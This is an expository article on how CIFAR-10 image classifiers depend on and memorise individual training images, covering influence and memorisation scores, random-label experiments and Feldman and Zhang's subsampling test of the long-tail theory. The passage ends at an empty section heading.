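# Training-data influence and memorisation in CIFAR-10 image classifiers

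## CIFAR-10 and what it means to depend on or memorise a training image

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, each with one of ten labels such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers use it to train and compare image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and return a label. A classifier's output depends on the photographs in its training set, some of which matter far more than others. The classifier labels a few of these photographs correctly only because they were in the training set. If researchers remove one of them and train again, the new classifier usually gives it a different label. They then say that the original classifier had memorised the photograph's label.

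Researchers use CIFAR-10 to study which training images a prediction depends on, and whether memorising atypical ones helps a classifier on images outside its training set. They also test whether the answers hold when the random seed or the network design changes. Without this check, the first two answers are of little use, because a list of important images that changes with every run reflects the run more than the data.

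### The dataset

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took the CIFAR-10 images from a larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The dataset's home page, Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists the classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickups.

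The same group made CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 for training. Several well-known memorisation experiments used CIFAR-100, and their numbers do not carry over to CIFAR-10 because, with a tenth as many examples per class, an unusual image in CIFAR-100 has fewer similar training images.

The usual measure of a classifier is its held-out accuracy, the share of images outside the training set that it labels correctly. For CIFAR-10, these are nearly always the 10,000 test images.

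Researchers keep returning to a dataset as small as CIFAR-10 mostly because networks train on it quickly. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) gives a recipe that trains a network of about two million parameters to 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor (GPU). A standard training run of ResNet-18, a common image network, takes about five minutes. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) still uses Jordan's recipe and reports runs of under four seconds on a single consumer GPU. At 3.29 seconds per run, one GPU can train about 26,000 networks a day. Researchers can therefore find out directly what a network would have done without a particular image, by leaving the image out, training again, and repeating until the result is stable.

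### What a training run is, and why two runs disagree

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each picture it computes ten scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. Training starts from random weights and proceeds in steps. Each step computes the loss on a batch of training images, a number that grows as the network's scores favour the wrong classes, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. In the 2026 version of the fast recipe, a batch holds 2,000 images and a run lasts eight epochs, or 200 steps. Most recipes also flip some pictures left to right and shift them by a pixel or two to add variety to the training data.

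The starting weights, the order of the images, and the flips and shifts applied to them are all chosen at random. A seed is the number that fixes these choices. Some randomness remains even with a fixed seed, because GPU software often performs low-level operations slightly differently each time to run faster.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, separated these sources on CIFAR-10. For each source, they trained a 14-layer network 100 times, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The networks reached about 90% accuracy, and two networks from the same group gave different labels to roughly 10.7% of the test images, almost regardless of which source varied. They also changed a single starting weight by one bit, the smallest change a computer can represent. After three epochs the altered network had 41% accuracy and the unaltered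 one had 31%. By the end both were back at about 90%, but over many such pairs the results varied nearly as much as they did with all the ordinary sources of chance combined. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found the same sensitivity when they disturbed a single weight early in training, and showed that it fades quickly as training goes on.

More careful programming could not remove this randomness, but its effect on overall accuracy is small. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, or 15 test images. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their seeds were hardly better in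 general.

The result for a single image, however, can change from run to run. One test photograph was classified correctly in 36.2% of those runs and another in 60.7%. For images like these, whether the classifier is right can only be described as a probability over seeds.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, put this into a formula. Let $f(S,\xi)$ be the output on some image of a network trained on the set $S$ with the random choices $\xi$. Then

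$$f(S,\xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi),$$

where $F(S)$ is the average output over all seeds and $\varepsilon$, which averages to zero, is the training noise. Only $F(S)$ belongs to the data. If a researcher trains one network with a photograph and one without it, and the two disagree about some test image, the disagreement may be pure $\varepsilon$; on CIFAR-10 the noise is often larger than the effect of swapping a good part of the training set.

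### Influence and memorisation, defined

For this reason the standard definitions compare probabilities. Write $S$ for the training set, $x_i$ for its $i$-th image and $S_{-i}$ for the set without that image. Let $P(x \mid S)$ be the probability, over seeds, that a network trained on $S$ gives image $x$ the label it carries in the dataset. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the leave-one-out influence of training image $i$ on any labelled image $x$ as, in this notation,

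$$\mathrm{infl}(i \to x) = P(x \mid S) - P(x \mid S_{-i}).$$

An influence of 0.1 means that, out of 100 runs, about ten more label $x$ correctly when image $i$ is in the training set than when it is left out. Influence can also be negative. For example, a cat mislabelled "dog" can make the network less accurate on a similar cat. Other researchers make the same comparison using the average of a finer-grained output, such as the loss, instead of the probability of a correct answer.

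The memorisation score is older by a year. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave what appears to be its first formal definition:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P(x_i \mid S) - P(x_i \mid S_{-i}).$$

An image's memorisation score is its influence on itself, obtained by setting $x = x_i$ in the influence formula. Many papers call it self-influence.

Suppose the training set contains a ship photographed from directly overhead, and a researcher trains 100 networks with the photograph and 100 without it. Of the networks trained with it, 95 classify it as a ship; of the others, 20 do. The memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, with an uncertainty of about 0.05 because of the limited number of runs. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when its score passes a fixed threshold such as 0.5, so this label counts as memorised. An ordinary ship on open water might be classified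 correctly by 99 of the networks trained with it and 98 of those trained without it, for a score of 0.01. Networks fit both photographs about equally well when trained on them, but only the overhead one needs to be in the training set to be classified reliably.

Feldman shows that the expected average memorisation score equals the expected gap between training and held-out accuracy. This is because the average probability of a correct label is training accuracy when each image is in the training set and, in effect, accuracy on unseen images when it is left out. If a CIFAR-10 classifier fits every training label and reaches 94% on new images, its average score should be near 0.06. Over 50,000 images, the scores would total about 3,000, which could be 3,000 fully memorised labels or a larger number of partly memorised ones.

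*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects to the word "memorisation", arguing that the score really measures generalisation because it records whether a network can label an image from the rest of the data. On CIFAR-100, the scores had almost no correlation (0.08) with the paper's own measure of memorisation, which is based on how well a network can predict random labels. The paper is right about the arithmetic. Once a network fits nearly all its training labels, the score is close to one minus the chance of labelling the image correctly without training on it, as Feldman and Zhang themselves observe. But this seems to be a problem with the name more than with the quantity. If a network cannot label an image from the rest of the data but can after training on it, it learned the label from that image. The score does not measure how much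 arbitrary material a network can store, which is a separate question.

A more practical weakness is that two nearly identical training photographs both get low scores, because removing one leaves the other in place and the network still answers correctly. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found such a case in CIFAR-10 after training 1,000 networks on random selections of its images. Including one photograph in training lowered the loss on that photograph by 0.6680, and including a look-alike lowered it by 0.6681. An image's influence on itself can therefore understate how much a network has stored about it.

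### Which images score high

Feldman and Zhang looked at images in three other datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled, while those with scores near 0 were clearly typical. An atypical image has the right label but looks unusual, like the overhead ship. An ambiguous image could fit more than one label, such as a blurred photo of an animal that might be a cat or a dog.

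*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) ranked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images by how often networks trained without an image label it correctly, and marked the lowest-ranked images as possibly mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical in form. Networks trained on 90% of the data still got these images wrong, sometimes doing worse than random guessing. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to regularities in the rest of the data, which pull ambiguous images further towards the wrong class as the training set grows.

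Sorting the high-scoring images automatically is hard. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) tried to do it by tracking which images a network learns late and which it forgets when it trains on a second split of the data. The CIFAR-10 trucks that networks learned first and never forgot were all shown from a similar perspective. Images learned late but never forgotten were correctly labelled and shown from a rare viewpoint. Forgetting identified mislabelled MNIST digits well, but ambiguous images made the result less clear on CIFAR-10.

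A low score is also ambiguous. The score is a difference, so it is small whether the network is right both with and without the image in its training set or wrong both times. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) makes this point about a version of CIFAR-10 whose labels come from paid online annotators and include their mistakes.

The same paper found that correct labels generally score lower than wrong ones, but a wrong label that the network never fits can score as low as an easy image of a cat.

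Memorising an atypical image, such as the overhead ship, may help a model classify other ships seen from above, but memorising a wrong label gives it no correct information. Feldman notes that memorising a wrong label can also reduce accuracy when the image has many correctly labelled neighbours. But Feldman also argues that when the training set has only one example of a rare kind of picture, there is no way to tell during training whether more of that kind will appear later. A high score therefore shows that the model's prediction of the label depended on the image being in the training set, but not whether memorising the image improved accuracy on other images.

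### The cost of measuring directly

The definitions suggest an obvious experiment: remove each image in turn and retrain. The trouble is the number of runs. If a network labels an image correctly with probability $p$, the share of correct answers in $k$ runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$, so reaching a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs. Networks trained on the full set can serve for every image at once. Those trained without image $i$ are of use only for image $i$, and the experimenter needs a fresh batch of them for each of the $n$ images. The total is on the order of

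$$\frac{n}{\sigma^2} = \frac{50{,}000}{0.1^2} = 5{,}000{,}000$$

runs for CIFAR-10 at a standard deviation of 0.1. Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than a quarter, a careful experimenter might manage with a little over a million, which is still a great many.

At five minutes a run, five million runs would occupy one GPU for about 47 years. Jordan's 3.29-second recipe cuts that to roughly 190 days, which is now feasible for a laboratory with a few dozen GPUs. A standard deviation of 0.1 is small enough to separate a memorisation score of 0.75 from zero, but too large to be of much use for measuring the influence of one image on another, where Feldman and Zhang count 0.15 as significant. Reducing it to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many runs, or about 52 GPU-years even with the fast recipe. Jiang and colleagues wanted to know how each image fares at every possible size of training set, and estimated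 that the naive approach would require training more than two trillion networks for CIFAR-10.

Retraining a network without one image is wasteful almost entirely because each run provides evidence about only that image. Feldman and Zhang avoided this by leaving out a large random part of the data in each run, so that every run provides evidence about every image.

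## Networks trained on random labels

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier memorises some of its training labels, but it could have worked out thousands of others from the rest of the images. If researchers give every training photograph a random label, one ship may be labelled "frog" and the next "deer", so no image helps the network to label any other. A network that fits all these labels must have memorised them. Nearly every label then has a memorisation score of about 0.9, because the network predicts it with a probability close to 1 after training on the image and about 0.1 otherwise.

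### Fitting labels that carry no information

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random label, kept that label fixed throughout training, and left the training settings as they were for the true labels. They tried small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks (networks that scan an image with small learned filters), and two multilayer perceptrons, which treat the pixels as one long list. These are their results without regularisation, the general name for techniques that discourage a network from overfitting:

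| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

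All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Random labels took longer to fit, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

The Inception network thus had a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 points with one set of labels and 90 with the other, although the network and the recipe were the same. An explanation of the small gap that mentions only the network and the recipe must therefore be wrong, or at least incomplete. Several standard explanations were of this kind. One relies on Rademacher complexity, which for a two-class problem is

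$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of functions available to the network, each of which returns +1 or −1, and the $\sigma_i$ are coin flips that serve as random labels. The quantity is near 0 if no function matches the flips better than chance, and 1 if every set of flips is matched perfectly by some function. Learning theory guarantees that error on new images exceeds training error by at most about this much. For a network that fits random labels the value is close to 1, so the guarantee is worthless because it allows any error up to 100%.

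Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the experiment also rules out the reply that training reaches only a small and simple part of what a network can represent, since the ordinary training procedure found the functions that fit the random labels.

Regularisation does not explain the small gap either. Random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) together raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Inception and the perceptrons still fitted random labels with weight decay, though AlexNet did not.

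In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that the result needs no new theory. He reproduces the experiment with a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, and argues that older bounds already cover it. These bounds depend on how briefly one can describe the function that training found, not on how many functions the network could represent. Writing down 50,000 random ten-way labels takes about 166,000 bits, and with a description that long the bound exceeds 100% error. For networks trained on the true labels, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% error on CIFAR-10. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations from simplicity because the length of a description depends on the language one chooses, so a preference for short descriptions brings in an assumption about the data. The dispute is about why networks generalise on real labels. Both sides accept that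 a network can fit its training set perfectly whether its accuracy on new images is good or no better than chance.

### Patterns before noise, usually

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks fit real data in the same way as noise. They randomised between 20% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels and followed a small convolutional network through training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. The network first learned patterns that many images share and later memorised the exceptions.

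They also found regularisation more useful than Zhang and colleagues had. Dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, was the most effective method they compared. With the right amount of dropout, networks had lower training accuracy on random labels but about the same held-out accuracy on real ones. Regularisers can therefore slow memorisation considerably, even if they are not the reason networks generalise.

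Some later work has also found that networks fit the right labels before the wrong ones. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports this order for multilayer perceptrons, whose test accuracy peaked before they began to fit the wrong labels. But in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic and a small network trained on MNIST fitted the wrong labels first. Both experiments used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set, whereas CIFAR-10 recipes nearly always use small batches.

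### Whether two networks memorise in the same way

Two networks that fit the same random labels might also agree on the labels of new images. Suppose memorisation worked like a lookup, giving each new image the label of the most similar training image, and all networks measured similarity the same way. The two networks would then give the same answer on every test image, even though no answer could be right.

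In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) compared 60 convolutional networks in October 2026, 20 in each of three conditions. The true-label networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10. The random-label networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, which were the same for all 20 networks. The random-pixel networks trained on images of independently drawn pixels, so their labels were also unrelated to the images. Within each condition, the networks differed only in their starting weights.

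To measure disagreement, Attri and Guth used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $p_m$ be the ten class probabilities that network $m$ gives for an image, and $\bar p$ the average of these over all $M=20$ networks. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),\qquad H(p)=-10\sum_k p_k\log_{10}p_k .$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. It is 0 when a network puts all its probability on one class and 10 when it spreads it evenly over the ten classes. The divergence is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If half the networks put all their probability on cat and the other half put it all on dog, the average prediction is an even split with an entropy of 3, the individual entropies are 0, and the divergence is 3. If every network splits its probability evenly between cat and dog, the divergence is 0 because their predictions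 are the same. A high divergence therefore means that the networks make confident predictions that contradict each other.

With true labels, the divergence stayed low on both training and test images. The random-label networks drifted apart partway through training and then agreed almost perfectly on the training images, as networks that all fit the same labels with near certainty must. On the test images, they grew more confident and disagreed more during training, while their accuracy stayed near 10%. The random-pixel networks showed an even sharper contrast. Attri and Guth also found that, across different starting weights, the labels that random-label networks gave to a test image were spread evenly over the ten classes.

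The networks therefore do not share a lookup rule. In the earlier split of a network's output into an average over seeds and training noise, the average for a test image is close to uniform over the classes, so nearly all of a single run's preference for particular classes is noise.

Attri and Guth calculated the divergence to expect from 20 equally confident networks that each pick a class at random. The random-pixel networks closely matched this calculation, but the random-label networks diverged less, which may mean that real photographs still make networks slightly more likely to give the same answers.

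The result agrees with older work on other networks. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) trained four networks on CIFAR-10: two copies of VGG11 with different seeds, the larger VGG13, and ResNet32, which has a different design. They generated images that the first VGG11 assigned strongly to a class and measured how differently the other three responded. Networks trained on true labels responded nearly identically, even across designs, while those trained on random labels responded very differently, even the two copies of VGG11. Gu and Tresp summed this up as "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize". The contrast is real, but "One way to Learn" is too strong, since Summers and Dinneen's networks gave different labels to about a tenth of the test images after training on true labels.

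### How often a network must see each image

Attri and Guth also counted how many times a network has to see an image before it memorises the label. They trained on nested parts of CIFAR-10, from 3,125 images up to all 50,000. The number of epochs is also the number of presentations per image. For each training set they recorded $t_{95}$, the first epoch at which training accuracy reached 95%. With the batch size and the size of the update steps fixed, the results for $n$ images fitted

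$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac{b}{n}.$$

The constant $a$ is the number of presentations each image would need even in a very large training set. It was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The constant $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. If $b$ is 75,000, a network needs about 59 presentations of each randomly labelled image when the training set has 3,125 images and about 36 when it has 50,000.

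With true labels, we would expect the count to fall as the training set grows, because each extra cat image helps the network label the others. With random labels, the fall is surprising. If the network stored each image and its label separately, like entries in a table, training on other images would not help it memorise a given image, and the count would be the same at every training-set size. If the images competed for limited capacity, the count would rise. Since it falls, the weight updates made for other images must help the network memorise the given image, even though their labels are unrelated to its label. The count also falls with random pixels, so the edges and textures that photographs share cannot be the whole cause.

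Multiplying the formula by $n$ gives the total number of presentations, $an+b$. One interpretation of the fit is that training needs $a$ presentations per image plus about 75,000 to get started, or 700 updates at the batch size of 108. A larger training set would spread these initial presentations over more images. This would also explain why $b$ is nearly the same in all three conditions, but Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open.

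The evidence for the formula itself is limited. It has two free constants and was fitted to five training-set sizes, with one training run at each. Attri and Guth call it a description, not a law. When they increased the batch size and the update steps in proportion to the training set, the count still fell for random labels. For random pixels, the advantage disappeared in the larger sets, and networks trained on 12,500 or more images did not fully memorise them within 100 epochs.

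Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend with a perceptron on MNIST, where fitting noise took more epochs as the training set grew. The difference may be due to spare capacity, since a network near its limit may well need more epochs as images are added. Attri and Guth counted epochs on a fairly wide network, and their narrower ones could not memorise the larger sets. The width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as $n^{0.4}$, so twice as many images needed a network about a third wider.

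### What carries over from one random task to another

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that training a network on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images sped up its later training on 25,000 different ones, with real or random labels. This would be expected if part of memorising does not depend on the particular labels. They traced part of the gain to the first layer, whose filters come to vary along the same directions as small patches of the images. With some settings, the first round of training instead slowed the second, because units in the later layers had specialised and stopped responding to new images.

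Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, trained a network with six convolutional layers on one random labelling of CIFAR-10 and then on another. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each further epoch on the first labelling saved about one epoch on the second. This roughly held even when the two rounds used different images. The saving disappeared when they drew new random labels after every epoch of the first round.

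To find which part of the network carried the gain, Yu and Guth kept one group of weights from the first round, reset the rest to their starting values, and trained on the second labelling. Keeping either the final layer or the convolutional layers preserved much of the gain. The final layer's weights had grown about 24-fold, and scaling them back to their original size removed that layer's gain. The same correction made almost no difference to the convolutional layers, so their gain comes from the structure of the weights, not their size. Part of that structure is the weights' covariance, which describes how they vary together. Images of random pixels also worked as a first task, and for a range of epochs they worked better than training on the second task itself, so a match to patches of natural photographs cannot fully explain the gain.

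*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) points to a similar division between layers. On CIFAR-10, the early layers of different networks were equally similar whether the labels were true or random, while the later layers were much more alike with true labels. The reusable part of memorisation thus seems to be mainly in the convolutional layers, and the part that varies with the seed nearer the output. However, Yu and Guth tested only one architecture and did not check whether the layers responsible for the gain also store the individual labels.

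### From random labels to real photographs

Unlike a random label, the correct label of an atypical photograph, such as the overhead ship, may help a network classify similar test images. Networks also have much less to memorise in real data. Arpit and colleagues measured how strongly each training example affected the loss in a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. A few examples had a large effect when the data was real, and nearly all of them did when it was random.

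Suppressing memorisation in networks trained on real labels has different effects on different datasets. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* describes a penalty that applies whenever a small added layer can predict arbitrary labels from a network's internal features. On ImageNet the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, and it helped substantially when the experimenters added wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy and left training accuracy unchanged. The proposed explanation is that a few images per class give a poor picture of what the class has in common, so a network does better if it also keeps the details of individual images. The tests did not include CIFAR-10, which has more images per class than CIFAR-100.

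## Feldman and Zhang's test of whether memorising helps accuracy

In 2020 Feldman and Zhang ran the best-known test of whether memorising unusual images makes a network more accurate. They estimated how much each training image helps networks to label each test image, then removed the most helpful training images and trained again. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but not CIFAR-10, so their accuracy figures don't apply directly to it.

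### The long-tail explanation

The test checks a theory that Feldman had published a year earlier, in which each class is a mixture of many kinds of picture. "Bird", for example, covers different species, close-ups, birds in foliage and birds against the sky. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare. Each rare kind is a tiny part of the data, but together they make up a large part of it, called the long tail. A training set will contain exactly one example of many of these rare kinds.

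Suppose a network cannot reliably label a rare kind of image until it has trained on at least one example. If the training set contains only one, the network has to memorise its label to get it right, and doing so helps it label other images of that kind. If the kind makes up about one in $n$ of all images, where $n$ is the size of the training set, memorising the example raises accuracy by about $1/n$. If the kind is so rare that it will practically never appear again, the network gains nothing. Both sorts of example appear once in the training set, so the network cannot distinguish them and can learn the useful ones only by memorising the useless ones as well.

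Feldman also calculated the cost of not memorising:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb E[\text{number of lone examples the classifier gets wrong}],$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb E\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a kind of picture. The chance that this kind appears exactly once among $n$ images is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the kinds that appeared once. Feldman's worked example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training images, and the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. This gives $\tau_1\approx 0.47/n$, about five times the frequency of the rarest kind. About 17% of the training images are the only ones of their kind. A classifier that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than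 that of the best possible classifier, which would be about 15% with ten classes.

These figures depend on the assumed frequencies, and nobody has a list of the kinds of picture in CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10. In 2019 the evidence that memorising helps accuracy was indirect. Some of it came from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the trained network. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, private training gave 82.7% accuracy and ordinary training of the same models gave 92.8%. Private training also adds noise, so reduced memorisation may not explain the whole ten-point gap.

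The theory can be tested because it predicts that many memorised training images each substantially raise accuracy on one or a few similar test images. Most of the test images that benefit should each benefit from only one training image. If two training images showed the same rare kind, each would be evidence that the other was not an outlier, and the network would have less need to memorise either image without supporting evidence.

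### Estimating every influence at once

Testing this means estimating the influence of every training image on every test image without removing the images one at a time. Feldman and Zhang proceeded as follows:

1. They drew a random 70% of the training images (35,000 for CIFAR-100) and trained a network on them from scratch.
2. They repeated this with new random subsets until they had $t$ networks. They used $t=4{,}000$ for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and $t=2{,}000$ for ImageNet.
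3. For each network, they recorded which training and test images it labelled correctly.
4. For each training image $i$ and each image $x$, they split the networks into those that had trained on $i$ and those that had not, and compared the two groups' accuracy on $x$.

Let $I_k$ be the subset for network $k$, $h_k(x)$ the label that network $k$ gives to $x$, and $y$ the label of $x$ in the dataset. The estimate is

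$$\widehat{\mathrm{infl}}(i\to x)=\Pr_k\left[h_k(x)=y\mid i\in I_k\right]-\Pr_k\left[h_k(x)=y\mid i\notin I_k\right].$$

With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 have trained on a particular photograph of a bee and about 1,200 have not. If 2,100 of the 2,800 correctly label a test photograph of another bee, and 600 of the 1,200 do, the training photograph's influence on the test photograph is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The same calculation with the training photograph as the test photograph ($x=x_i$) gives its memorisation score.

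A full CIFAR-100 run of their ResNet-50 took about four hours on one GPU. At 70% of that time per run, 4,000 runs would take roughly 15 months. At the full four hours per run, the five million runs of the leave-one-out experiment would take more than 2,000 years.

The result is the average effect of adding an image to a random selection of the others, in networks trained on less data than usual, which is not quite the leave-one-out influence. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, asked for a comparison with direct estimation and suggested using CIFAR-10. Feldman and Zhang replied that their method was formally equivalent to the direct one and estimated all the values together. This is true of the average over random selections, but it does not show how close that average is to leave-one-out influence. They also explained why they trained each network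 on 70% of the data. Networks trained on half the data are noticeably less accurate than networks trained on all of it, and with a share much above 70%, too few networks would be trained without each image.

Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, later made such a comparison on CIFAR-100. For each of 150 random images, they trained one network without the image and compared it with one network trained on the full training set. The scores had a correlation of 0.76 with subsampled estimates from 250 networks. Each direct score came from a single pair of runs and contained a lot of training noise, so the real agreement is probably better than 0.76.

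### How precise the estimates are

Let $p$ be the smaller of the shares of images that a subset includes and leaves out, here 0.3. Feldman and Zhang proved that the expected squared error of an estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}+\frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}.$$

The first term comes from the networks that did not train on the image and the second from those that did. The last term allows for the possibility that, by bad luck, one of the groups is very small. For $t=4{,}000$ it is $e^{-75}/2$, which is practically zero. This leaves

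$$\frac{1}{1{,}200}+\frac{1}{2{,}800}\approx 0.0012,$$

a standard deviation of at most about 0.035. For ImageNet, with half as many networks, the limit is about 0.049.

The real error is smaller, partly because the proof uses separate networks for the two groups, while in practice every network can serve in either. The variance of the share of correct answers among $k$ networks is also at most $1/(4k)$. With both corrections, the standard deviation for CIFAR-100 is at most about 0.017, and it is lower for images that nearly all networks get right or nearly all get wrong.

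### Choosing which pairs to count

Feldman and Zhang counted a training image and a test image as a high-influence pair if they had the same class, the training image's memorisation score was at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15.

Even small errors in the influence estimates matter because CIFAR-100 has five million pairs of training and test images with the same class. With a threshold of 0.15, a pair whose true influence is 0.13 can be selected if its estimate is too high, and a pair at 0.16 can be missed if its estimate is too low. To find a threshold that limits this problem, Feldman and Zhang ran the whole selection on CIFAR-100 twice, each time with 2,000 networks. At 0.15, the two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other. The memorisation threshold needed less care because there are only 50,000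 memorisation scores.

Feldman and Zhang used the same thresholds for all three datasets, although the ImageNet estimates are noisier. They also compared several network designs on CIFAR-100 and found mostly the same images with each.

### What happened to accuracy

The number of high-influence pairs differed greatly between the datasets:

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images affected | Share of the test set | Affected by only one training image |
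|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has few pairs, as the theory suggests, because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. In the other two datasets, nearly 90% of the affected test images depended on a single training image.

Feldman and Zhang then removed every CIFAR-100 training image that belonged to a pair, which was at most 1,015 images, or 2% of the training set. Test accuracy, averaged over 100 runs, fell by 2.54 points, from 76.06% to 73.52%. Their networks trained on a random 70% of the images, which left out 15,000, reached 72.3%, less than four points below the accuracy with the full training set.

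Almost all of the lost accuracy came from the 888 affected test images, where accuracy dropped from 72.14% to 45.38%. These images are 8.88% of the test set, so they account for 2.38 of the 2.54 lost points. The other 9,112 account for the remaining 0.16, which is within the margin of error. The removed training images therefore helped networks label the 888 test images and had almost no effect on the rest. This is good evidence for the theory because the retrained networks were not used to choose the pairs.

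The 2.54 points are specific to this test set, because Feldman and Zhang chose these training images for their effect on it. A new set of 10,000 test images would contain other rare kinds of picture, so accuracy on it would probably fall less if these training images were removed and more if others were.

Most memorised images also had no effect that the test could detect. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, and at most 1,015 of them belonged to a pair. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that networks memorise many useless labels. But the pairs alone don't show whether the other 17,000 images are useless or have many effects too small to pass the threshold.

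A second removal experiment measures their combined effect. For a series of thresholds, Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images with a memorisation score above the threshold, and separately removed the same number at random. Removing the memorised images lowered accuracy more. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for a random 32%. Feldman and Zhang think this is probably because most randomly chosen images are easy ones that a network can do without. The difference of 0.8 points is modest, but the memorised group also includes mislabelled images and outliers, which we would not expect to help much.

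Memorised images may also help in ways that a search for similar pairs would miss. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up the three handwritten digits in an input. They mixed in characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, each used only once in training. Networks that processed each symbol separately could handle inputs with two of these characters if they had memorised the training data. Networks that could not memorise because of strong weight decay did much worse. However, this is an artificial task in which the parts of an input combine by simple addition, and nobody has measured how much this kind of benefit matters for photographs.

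### A shortcut that failed

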